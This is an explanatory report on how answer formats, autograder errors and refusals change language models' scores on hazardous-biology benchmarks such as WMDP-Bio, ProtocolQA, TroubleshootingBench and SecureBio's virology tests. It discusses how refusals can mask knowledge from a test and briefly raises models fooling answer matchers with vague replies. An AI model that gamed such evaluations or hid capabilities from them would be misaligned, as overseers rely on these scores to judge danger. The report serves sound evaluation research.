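A marking method can give a plausible total score even when it marks many answers incorrectly. The true-or-false method gave the model a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often credited the wrong problems. The errors happened to cancel out for this model, but they might not for a stronger or weaker one.

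The researchers hand-marked 800 replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions from four leading models. They spent more than a minute on each reply and could use web search and calculators. Recent language models given the reference answer agreed with the human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. When two strong models, DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini, marked replies without the reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were wrong replies that they accepted as correct.

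This is good evidence that language models can compare a reply with a reference answer, but weaker evidence that they can recognise correct science. The human markers often lacked the expertise to check the reference answers, so they too could only compare replies with them. The study also excluded questions with more than one correct answer, which are the hardest to mark.

Across 17 models, answer matching by DeepSeek v3 cost no more in total than a multiple-choice test, and matching by a cheaper model, Llama-4-Scout, cost less. Models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They often solved the problem first, found that their result wasn't listed, and then started again or checked the options one by one. The researchers didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by being vague or giving several answers at once. They suggest also publishing a multiple-choice score, so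 that a model that scored high only on answer matching would look suspicious.

### How marking errors change a score

A marker can reject a correct reply or accept a wrong one. Sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong replies that it rejects. If p is the share of replies that are really correct, then

observed score = p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)

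Suppose 60% of a model's replies are correct, and the marker accepts 90% of correct replies (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of wrong ones (its specificity). Correct replies that the marker accepts make up 54% of all replies, and wrong replies that it accepts make up another 2%, so the model scores 56%.

Strict and lenient markers move the score in opposite directions:

| Marker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score if 20% are correct | Score if 60% are correct | Score if 90% are correct |
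|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 95% | 22% | 56% | 81.5% |
| Strict | 80% | 99% | 16.8% | 48.4% | 72.1% |
| Lenient | 99% | 80% | 35.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |

A strict marker lowers strong models' scores the most because they have more correct replies for it to reject, while a lenient marker raises weak models' scores the most because they have more wrong replies for it to accept. The marker in the first row makes both kinds of error, so it raises a true score of 20% and lowers one of 60%. Its errors cancel out only when a third of the replies are correct.

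Real markers can differ enough for this to matter. Liu and colleagues compared a pure language-model marker with ReVeL's mixture of fixed rules and a language model, using 600 replies from four benchmarks. On MMMU, the language model accepted every correct reply and 5.4% of the wrong ones. The mixture accepted 93.2% of the correct replies and 1.3% of the wrong ones. If 60% of a model's replies were correct, the first marker would report 62.2% and the second 56.4%. (These rates come from a fraction of the 600 replies, so a handful of different marks would shift them.)

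A developer that knows its marker's error rates can run the formula backwards:

p = (observed score − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, a model scores 66% on multiple choice and 48% on the same questions without options, but this 18-point gap means little until someone has measured the marker's error rates. If the strict marker produced the 48%, then 59.5% of the replies were actually correct and the gap is 6.5 points. If the lenient marker produced it, 35.4% were correct and the gap is 30.6 points.

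### Checking autograders in hazardous biology

The correction works only if the error rates come from replies like the ones in the test. Little evidence is available for hazardous biology. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an autograder built at RAND, an American research organisation. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The autograder scored 11 language models partly on written protocols for common laboratory techniques that could help someone make stand-ins for biological threats.

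In preliminary checks, the autograder matched human experts who used the same rubrics. Persaud and colleagues say firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study of its accuracy. They also want to improve how the rubrics handle clarity and the order of steps, since a protocol that includes every required step can still fail in the lab if two of them are in the wrong order.

A second RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at the size of the errors. It used 48 biology questions from the earlier work, each with a rubric of 1 to 22 points. Three biologists with doctorates had marked one reply to each question, and the study treated the average of their marks as the correct mark. When GPT-4.1 received the whole rubric in a single prompt, its marks were off by an average of 12% of the scale, compared with about 19% for three people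 without advanced biology training. GPT-4.1's advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual markers.

The choice of autograder made a large difference. With the same rubric, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 26%, but by about 16% when it checked one rubric point at a time. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse when it checked points one at a time. More complex methods, such as having a language model rewrite the rubric first, generally didn't help.

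An average error of 12% can't be put into the formula above, because the average treats marks that are too high the same as marks that are too low. The total score moves by 12 points if all the errors go one way, but may hardly change if they go both ways. A bigger weakness is that all 48 replies came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model. A stronger model's mistakes are likely to be subtler and its prose more convincing, so an autograder might accept more of its wrong answers. Dev and colleagues advise test developers to check their autograders against specialists before use. For a safety test, the replies used in that check should come from the model under assessment and include both accepted and rejected ones.

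### Correct answers that are missing from the key

Even a perfect matcher will reject a correct reply if the key doesn't include it. The rubric for the long yeast answer gives credit for proposing to repeat the test with only the temperature changed. A model might instead suggest letting the first cup cool and adding fresh yeast. If the cup then foams, the sugar and the cooled water were fine, and the original yeast must have been the problem. This is a sensible check, but the rubric gives it no credit.

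A correct open-ended answer can be marked wrong if the answer key doesn't include it. Multiple choice largely avoids this problem because the model only has to find the best answer on the list. An incomplete key can therefore lower a model's open-ended score relative to its multiple-choice score, even when both tests measure the same ability. ReVeL's synonyms help with different wordings of one answer, but a different correct answer needs its own entry in the key. Questions about experimental design are especially prone to this problem because there are often several good ways to run an experiment.

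Sometimes it is hard to tell whether two answers are the same. Chemists can write one molecule as several strings in SMILES, a text notation. Liu and colleagues turned the EMMA questions that involved SMILES into true-or-false lists because they didn't want to rely on a language model to compare the structures. Other answers are easier to test than to match. If the task is to write a working program, running the program is more reliable than comparing it with a reference program.

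### Refusals

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so some replies to a hazardous-biology question contain no answer. A tester can count these refusals as wrong or leave them out of the total, and that choice can make a gap between scores on different answer formats appear or disappear.

Suppose a model faces 100 multiple-choice items, refuses 5 and gets 66 right. On the open-ended version it refuses 30 and gets 48 right.

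| How refusals count | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 66 of 100 = 66% | 48 of 100 = 48% | 18 points |
| Removed from the total | 66 of 95 = 69.5% | 48 of 70 = 68.6% | 0.9 points |

These numbers are invented, but refusal rates could plausibly differ because choosing option (b) reveals very little, while writing out a protocol produces the text that the training was meant to prevent. The size of the difference on real hazardous questions is unclear.

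Both ways of counting refusals can give a misleading score. If refusals count as wrong, a cautious model could pass a rule-out test despite knowing every answer, and anyone who found a way around the refusals might get that knowledge. Removing refusals assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it declined, which are likely to be the most hazardous ones. The two formats also no longer cover the same items. A developer can avoid most of the problem by testing a version of the model without refusal training. An outside tester without access to such a version can at least report the refusal rate and the score under each method.

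General-purpose marking tools may hide refusals altogether. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), human annotators labelled refusals "no valid answer", the same label they gave to irrelevant replies and replies that ran out of space. The annotators recorded the reason each time, but an accuracy score counts all of these replies as wrong.

### Multiple choice has marking errors too

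Software can check exactly whether a model's letter matches the correct one, but it first has to find that letter in the reply. This is easy when the model replies "Answer: C" and harder when it writes several paragraphs of reasoning. Molfese and colleagues studied this problem with eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four people read a sample of 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected version of MMLU and recorded which option each reply gave as its answer.

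The standard way to extract an answer is to search the reply for text patterns, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. When the instructions told models to reply in a fixed format, the patterns' agreement with human readers was 97.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement. When models reasoned before answering, agreement fell to 84.3. On the full set of questions, the patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies, and in 11.3% of those on science and mathematics. Language models built to extract answers found more of them, which raised the tested models' average score on the same replies from 57.6% to 60.3%.

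These extractors make a different mistake by picking an answer even when a reply contradicts itself. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers treated contradictory replies like this as invalid, but the extractor picked an answer. Of 1,000 replies altered to contain such contradictions, the better of the two extractors flagged only 1.9%. When a reply was deliberately ambiguous, the extractors sometimes answered the question themselves, so the tested model could get credit for the extractor's knowledge.

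Larger models probably follow formatting instructions more reliably, and a fixed reply format removes most of these errors. But the small models scored about 2 points lower when they had to reply in a fixed format than when they could reason first.

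## Hazardous biology knowledge: the same questions with and without options

Most of the format experiments described so far used questions on school science, mathematics or general knowledge. Safety decisions about biology depend on more specialised questions, and WMDP-Bio is a widely used public set of these. Researchers have tested models on it with the questions hidden, with the options hidden, with extra options and with two questions at once.

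### What WMDP-Bio measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each. As proxies, the questions test knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000.

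The researchers also held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published ones, which is some evidence that the proxy works. But the comparison can't show how much the options help, because the researchers tested both sets as multiple choice.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. WMDP-Bio is therefore useful only for ruling out danger, and current models no longer score low enough for it to rule out much. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models scored between 78.1% and 86.4%. Developers still use the original four-option format. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for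 example, includes results on all 408 WMDP chemistry questions in that format.

### Answering without the question

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model stays ignorant of hazardous biology if its developer removes the relevant texts from its training data. They needed a test that measured knowledge, so they first checked WMDP-Bio for clues that would let a model guess the answers.

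Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, about what a model would score if it knew the answers to 28% of the items and guessed at random on the rest.

Three language models then answered using only the options, without seeing the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its reported training data ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

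All three models got the same 405 items right, which is 31.81% of the test. If they had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20 items. With their actual scores, but still independently, all three would have been right on only about 180. The models must have been responding to the same features of the options, or drawing on the same knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 items and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. Based on the published figures, the three models' options-only scores on this subset are about 34%, 29% and 27%, which is close to chance. These scores overstate how robust the subset is, because the researchers selected the items using the same models' answers. A newer model might still find clues in them.

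The 405 removed items still had some value, because models can use real knowledge to answer from the options alone. The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that they did so on many of these items. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The strong filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier screened the flagged documents and restored some of them.

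| Training data | All 1,273 items | The 405 removed items | The 868 robust items | 1,076 items with cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strong filter, which took biology papers out of the training data, cut the score on the 405 items removed from the test by 24 points. It should have had little effect if those items tested only whether a model can spot long answers. After the usual correction for guessing, the filter roughly halved the scores on both the removed items and the robust ones. O'Brien and colleagues take the higher scores on the removed items as confirmation that the test contains exploitable patterns. They are probably right, but those items also seem to be easier biology questions, and a developer who discards them loses some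 information about what a model knows.

Removing these 405 questions matters less for strong models. Even if Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 86.4% on the full test, got all 405 right, its score on the other 868 would still be about 80%. So the clues can't account for the high scores of current models, although working backwards from the options after reading the question still might.

### One set of models, two conclusions

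The last column of the table comes from cloze scoring, in which the model never sees the list of answers. The software chooses among the four answers using the probability the model assigns to each, adjusted for length, so chance is still 25%. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to find questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" among the options. They removed 197 questions this way, leaving 1,076.

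On the cloze items, both filtered models scored at chance, as if filtering had removed all the knowledge the test can detect. On the robust multiple-choice items, the same models scored about 9 points above chance, and filtering had removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Random error with this many questions is about 1.5 points, too small to explain the 9-point gap. A developer using these scores to rule out hazardous knowledge could reach a different conclusion depending on the question format.

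Format also changes which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking suppressed knowledge slightly better on the multiple-choice items, while filtering did slightly better on the cloze items.

One possible explanation is that the filtered models had seen too few multiple-choice biology questions to be good at the format. The researchers checked this by training an unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with specialist biology removed. Both gained about 2 points on the robust items, so the difference between them stayed the same. Unfamiliarity with the format would also have lowered the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but those were their higher scores.

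The filtered models most plausibly kept enough general biology knowledge to reject some wrong options when they could compare them, but not enough to assign the right answer a high probability on its own. Cloze scoring could also be a less sensitive measure. In the comparison of marking methods on mathematics problems, it agreed with the correct marks barely more often than chance. It does detect some biology knowledge, though, since the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. If the filtered models had kept half of that lead over chance, as they did in multiple choice, they would have scored about 31%, but they scored 24.4% and 26.8%.

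That reading is tentative because the two subsets contain different items, so the difference between the columns does not isolate the effect of format. At least 208 of the 405 items that the researchers removed from the multiple-choice subset are still in the cloze subset. The models are also small and weak by current standards, as the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test.

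A developer trying to rule out hazardous knowledge should give more weight to the higher score. A model that can recognise a correct answer in a list could help a user who already has a few candidate answers. A score at chance would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge in multiple choice than in cloze scoring, because the model would have failed even with the options to compare.

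Cloze scoring also can't register refusals, because the model doesn't write an answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the options from WMDP questions and found that two small models sometimes refused open-ended versions of questions they answered in multiple choice.

### More options and paired questions

A developer can also keep the answer options and add more. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, tried this on WMDP-Bio with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They added city names as wrong answers, which anyone who knows any biology could easily rule out. For example, one question asks which body cavity contains the pituitary gland, and the options include Delhi, Kyoto and Minsk alongside the cranial and spinal cavities.

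Going from four options to ten still lowered the models' scores by 9% to 13%, and going to 26 lowered them by 11% to 17%. These are relative drops, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as 10%. All five models tested this way showed a similar pattern.

Fewer lucky guesses can't fully explain the drops in score. A model that scores 85% with four options knows 80% of the answers, if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it treated the added cities as possible answers and guessed among all ten options, it would score 82%, a relative drop of less than 4%. With 26 options, the drop would be about 5%. The measured drops were at least twice as large, so a model at that level must have missed some questions whose answers it knew. The longer lists therefore also added a difficulty unrelated to biology.

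Ivanov and Volkov also tried asking two questions at once, with the model replying with two digits, one for each answer. The relative drop ranged from 1.2% for Mistral Large to 31.6% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers calculated these drops per question, so the fall isn't just a result of needing two correct answers for one mark. The paper prints two sets of figures for this experiment, and their labels were probably swapped, because the smaller set is labelled as relative but fits absolute drops in percentage points.

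A second layout combined the answers into a single list. Two questions with four options each give 16 possible pairs, and the model had to pick one pair. Drops now ranged from 11.3% to 35.5%, but different models were affected most. Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop rose from 2.6% in the first layout to 16.8% in the second, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 31.2% to 17.4%. The questions and correct answers were the same in both layouts, but the two Gemini models' drops were far apart in the first and almost equal in the second.

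Some of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the format. Ivanov and Volkov trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired questions from the chemistry part of WMDP, then tested them on biology. GPT-4o's drop shrank from 8.5% to 5.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 31.6% to 23.7%. Showing models four worked examples in the prompt, without further training, made no significant difference.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers expected reasoning models to handle both changes better, but they didn't test any. For developers, the practical lesson is that a harder version of an old test may be harder because of its layout, in which case a lower score isn't evidence of weaker biology knowledge.

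### Choosing biological software from 53 options

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), compares multiple-choice and open-ended answers more directly. Models had to name the right software for a biological task, such as predicting a protein's structure or designing a new protein. Using such software usually takes expertise, and a model that recommends the right program removes a small part of that barrier.

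The test has 61 questions. Thirty-two are plain questions about what a program does, and 29 describe a scenario with a particular goal that carries some risk. Every question comes in two formats. In multiple choice, the model picks from 53 program names, printed without descriptions. In the open-ended format, it has to name a suitable program itself. The researchers gave seven models web search and ran every question three times in each format:

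- Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, which are closed models that outsiders can use only through their developers' services.
- DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download.

On the plain questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the options. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7, which lost marks because it or a content filter blocked some requests. All seven scored slightly higher with the options than without them, a much smaller gap than the 30 to 40 points that the Test Exploiters study found for large models.

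A small gap is likely on RAND's test, partly because blind guessing adds little to a score when there are 53 options. If one program is correct, a guess succeeds 1.9% of the time, so a model that knows 80% of the answers gains 0.4 percentage points from guessing, compared with 5 on a four-option test. Some questions have several correct programs, but even with three the gain is about 1 point.

The options also contain few clues. They are bare names, so the correct answer doesn't stand out by being longer and more carefully qualified than the others, as it often does in WMDP-Bio. A model can't easily work backwards from a name it doesn't recognise. It would have to look the program up, and with web search it can look up suitable programs in the open-ended format too. A few searches give it a list of candidates, so answering the open-ended version partly means choosing from options the model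 has found itself.

The marking probably narrowed the gap somewhat further. In multiple choice, a model could earn credit only for the correct programs on the list of 53. In the open-ended format, it could also earn credit for any other program that RAND's biologists judged suitable and specific enough after reviewing the literature. This avoids penalising good answers missing from the key, but it makes the open-ended marking more lenient.

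The test is also too small to measure a gap of a few points. Each of its 32 questions is worth about 3 points, and at a score of 80% the standard error is about 7 points. Asking each question three times doesn't make the set of questions any larger. All seven models did better with the options, which suggests that the gap is real. But this is weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be, because one or two awkward questions could have affected every model.

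A developer can't apply the small gap RAND found between scores with and without options to WMDP-Bio, because the tests differ in the number of options, what the options reveal and whether the model can search the web. RAND's result does show that removing the options need not lower a score much when they offered little help.

### Refusals in the scenario questions

Scores on the scenarios were mostly between about 30% and 70%, again generally higher with the options. These results are harder to interpret because the four closed models often refused or ran into content filters, and RAND's software ended an attempt the first time either happened. A model that is blocked on half of the questions can't score above 50%, regardless of its biology knowledge. Refusals may also distort the gap between the two formats.

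The open-weight models' results are easier to interpret because these models refused much less often. They too did worse on the scenarios than on the plain questions, so refusals don't explain the whole decline. Lee and colleagues warn against concluding that models struggle to apply what they know in context. The researchers wrote the scenarios separately instead of adding context to the plain questions, so the scenarios may simply be harder.

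The study has no human baseline either. A score of 80% on the plain questions might match a specialist's score or fall well short of it. Finding out would require specialists to take the same test in both formats, because the options may help people more or less than they help models.

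## Laboratory troubleshooting tests in three answer formats

RAND's study had no human scores, but specialists have taken tests of troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment failed. OpenAI removed the answer options from ProtocolQA and had specialists take the new version. Specialists also took SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers similar skills, in multiple-response format.

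### ProtocolQA without its options

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). The developers chose this format to make marking easier, which Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) call a concession in *LABBench2*, their paper on LAB-Bench's successor.

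A ProtocolQA question follows the same pattern as the yeast story. It presents a common published protocol containing a serious error, describes what happened in the laboratory, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions so that the model must write its own short answer. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (the safety report published with them), the company says this makes the test harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided a new human baseline.

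| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | About 79%, using Google | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| OpenAI models, 2024 | o1-preview: 81% | |
| OpenAI models, 2025 | | o3 and o4-mini: all versions below 54%, all but one below 42% |
| OpenAI models, April 2026 | | GPT-5.5 and the models compared with it: all below 54% |

The only version above 42% was an o3 that could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The 2026 row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which compares the models only with the 54% figure.

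No model has a score in both columns, so the table allows only a rough estimate of the format gap for models. If o3 would have done at least as well as o1-preview with options, the o3 versions that scored below 42% without them lost at least 39 points. Specialists lost about 37 points. Removing the options therefore seems to have hurt people and models by similar amounts, and models went from scoring slightly above the specialists to somewhat below them.

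The human figures come from different groups, and the 19 scientists may have worked under different conditions from the earlier group. Guessing explains only part of the drop. With four options, blind guessing would raise a score of 42% to 56.5%, still more than 20 points below 79%. The rest could come from clues in the options, working backwards from them, differences between the groups, or the way OpenAI marked the free answers.

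*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, reports that GPT-4o marks the answers using a prompt. The study gives no error rates for this marking, and the answer key may leave out some sensible fixes. If GPT-4o also marked the specialists' answers, those omissions would have lowered their scores too, so the comparison between models and specialists would be more reliable than either percentage alone.

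A lack of training on the task doesn't seem to explain why models fall short. Wallace and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as capable as possible in hazardous biology. Because protocol debugging was its weakest skill relative to specialists, they had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. The model still scored below the 54% baseline, though a stronger model than this 2025 one might gain more from the same training.

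### Whose score is 54%?

OpenAI staff have given the 54% figure two labels. Both system cards call it the consensus of the experts, while Wallace and colleagues call it the accuracy of the expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four in five of the others.

The expert consensus score and the 80th-percentile expert score are different measures. For a multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues define the consensus as the option that the largest number of experts picked. The consensus often scores higher than most individuals, because people who don't know an answer tend to scatter across the wrong options while those who know it agree. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the consensus scored 80%, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%.

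"Consensus" is probably the right label for ProtocolQA. The o3 card gives it next to a separate median, and the GPT-5.5 card repeats it a year later, but in almost exactly the same wording, so the repetition is weak confirmation. Neither card explains how OpenAI found a consensus among answers that 19 scientists wrote in their own words. It might have grouped the answers by meaning, or counted a question as correct when most of the scientists got it right.

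The label affects what a future score would mean. Under one label, a model scoring 55% would have beaten the pooled judgement of 19 scientists, while under the other it would have beaten most of them individually but still trailed three or four.

### How precise 108 questions can be

The standard error of a score p on n questions is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 54% on 108 questions has a standard error of 4.8 points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 9 points either way. The same experts could plausibly have scored anywhere from 45% to 63% on another 108 questions of the same kind. The median of 42% has a similar margin.

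Comparing a model with experts on the same questions is more precise, because an easy set raises both scores. The precision depends on how many questions only one side got right. Suppose the experts' consensus is right on 58 questions and a model on 46, a gap of 12 questions, or 11 percentage points. If only the experts got 26 questions right and only the model got 14 right, the margin of error on the gap is also about 11 points, so the difference could be chance. If those counts were 16 and 4, the margin would shrink to 8 points and the experts' lead would be fairly secure. The total scores are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell whether the lead could be chance.

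OpenAI's printed error bars show how much a model's score would vary if it took the same test again. The company calculates them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each problem. OpenAI warns that this can make the intervals too narrow on small question sets, because it mostly ignores chance in which questions are on the test.

### Two successors to ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA was public before OpenAI rewrote it, so models may have been trained on discussions of its questions. A model with web access might also find the original protocol and spot the altered step. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues blocked certain websites, including a large public library of protocols.

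OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench avoids the problem by using protocols that were not online. PhD scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, and had to change several steps in any that came from a publication. OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 protocols and used three short-answer questions for each. The errors often involve physical technique, such as how someone broke up a tissue sample.

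Twelve scientists answered one question per protocol, and Wallace and colleagues tested models on the same 52 questions. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, which OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. With twelve scientists, this is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two of them could change it. The choice of questions adds uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way. In August 2025, every model in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) scored below 36.4%.

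The second successor, ProtocolQA2, is part of LABBench2 and has 125 open-ended tasks with longer protocols. In some of them, the model must find the error in a PDF. The prompt asks for a single important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. If a model answered the yeast question with "the water was too hot, or the yeast was old, or there was too little sugar", an autograder would have difficulty marking the reply fairly, because it contains the correct answer but only as one of several guesses.

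Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on its predecessor, LAB-Bench, across the task types the two benchmarks share. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to making the tasks more realistic, for example by requiring open answers and having models find or read whole documents. They also replaced most of the questions, so the share of the drop due to answer format is unknown.

LABBench2 grades some open answers without an answer key. When a question asks for a pair of primers (short pieces of DNA that mark out the stretch to be copied), many designs would work, so software simulates the copying reaction with the model's design and checks the result. This avoids the problem of correct answers missing from the key, but it can't be used for a question about why someone's cells died.

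### Tacit knowledge

OpenAI kept the multiple-choice format in another test of practical skill. The test covers troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents, and has never published the questions. Some require knowing people in the field, and others require having tried the protocol.

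In 2025, every tested version of o3 and o4-mini scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). In April 2026, GPT-5.5 still scored below the consensus. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation per answer, scored just above it at 81.67%.

Besides the ordinary score on this test, OpenAI takes the unusual step of reporting what the score would be if every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer had been correct. This gives an upper limit on what the model might know, which suits a test meant to rule out danger. It can also reverse the gap between formats. In the earlier example, where the model refused 5 questions with options and 30 without, counting refusals as correct gives 71% with options and 78% without.

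Other tests on a similar subject are open-ended. Wallace and colleagues mention a brainstorming set on tacit knowledge, also made with Gryphon Scientific, but they used it to train gpt-oss, so it couldn't serve as a fair test of that model. OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions, also made with Gryphon, cover the same five stages of making a biological threat as the multiple-choice test. An autograder marks the answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI first checked the autograder's marks with a biosecurity expert and adjusted it.

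The expert baseline on the long-form questions is only about 20%. Versions of o3 and o4-mini without refusal training scored above 20% on every stage, and OpenAI says the test is reaching saturation, where it no longer separates strong models. So o3 beat the expert baseline on long-form questions but fell short of the consensus when given answer options, the reverse of the ProtocolQA result.

This is very little evidence about the effect of the answer options, because the two tests also use different questions and different baselines. One baseline is the pooled answer of a group, while Wallace and colleagues call the other approximate and don't say whether it is an average, a median or something else. A demanding rubric can also lower every score, including the experts'. The released models refuse so many of the long-form questions that gpt-oss scores zero, although it answers the multiple-choice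 ones.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's test has 322 questions, 221 of which come with an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation made the questions. Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each problem without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out material it judged too hazardous.

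In the multiple-response format, the virologists averaged 22.1%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when compared with each on the questions that virologist had answered. In April 2026, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded until then. It beat every virologist, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

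Experts get plenty of time on tests of this kind. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they had 15 to 30 minutes for each multiple-response question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

A rough calculation shows how far all-or-nothing marking lowers these scores. Suppose every question had six statements and mistakes were independent. Then the share of questions fully right is the share of statements judged correctly, raised to the sixth power, and the calculation can run backwards:

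| | Questions fully right | Implied share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 22.1% | 78% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 90% |

The model's score is more than twice the virologists', but on single statements it leads by about 12 points. The true shares for single statements are probably somewhat lower than these, because someone who misreads the experiment will misjudge several statements at once. The model leads under either way of counting, but whether it is "twice as good as an expert" depends on the format.

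In its o3 card, OpenAI reports earlier results on 350 similar virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. The format was more lenient, with test-takers picking one option. Wallace and colleagues describe the Virology Capabilities Test as an updated version of the same evaluation. Humans averaged 40% in the single-choice format and 22.1% in the multiple-response format. If the single-choice questions had four options, correcting 40% for blind guessing gives 20%. This may be close to 22.1% only by coincidence, because the questions aren't identical and the stricter format also changes the marking.

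The single-choice format told OpenAI little about its newer models. Every model it tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average.

Ho and Berg compare the test's three formats, which implies that somebody has run the open-ended version. But SecureBio reports no open-ended scores alongside its scores for o3 and GPT-5.5. The 322 questions would measure the format gap in virology well if SecureBio released matched scores for models and people.

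An open-ended version would also test SecureBio's explanation of the results. Each accepted answer is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contains the combined views of many specialists, while any one virologist knows only part of the field. Recognising a consensus view in a list of statements may be easier than producing it, so part of the models' lead might disappear without the options. But the virologists would lose the same help, and on ProtocolQA people's scores fell about as much as models' did.

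### Newer tests from SecureBio

SecureBio has made two more multiple-response tests on the same pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine molecular biology laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. World Class Bio, the rubric-marked test of rare specialist knowledge, has grown from 70 questions in 2025 to 96.

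The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including Beam, on these tests and on a revised Virology Capabilities Test with 279 questions. Its virology scores cover only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%.

| Test | Format | Questions | Human score | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Multiple response | 322 (107 for open-weight models) | Average 22.1% (21.1%) | 52.0% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
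| Human pathogens | Multiple response | 100 | Median below 31% | 64.7% | Beam, 61% |
| Molecular biology | Multiple response | 200 | Median below 33% | 56.2% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World Class Bio | Open-ended, rubric | 96 | Mean below 14% | 53.2% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

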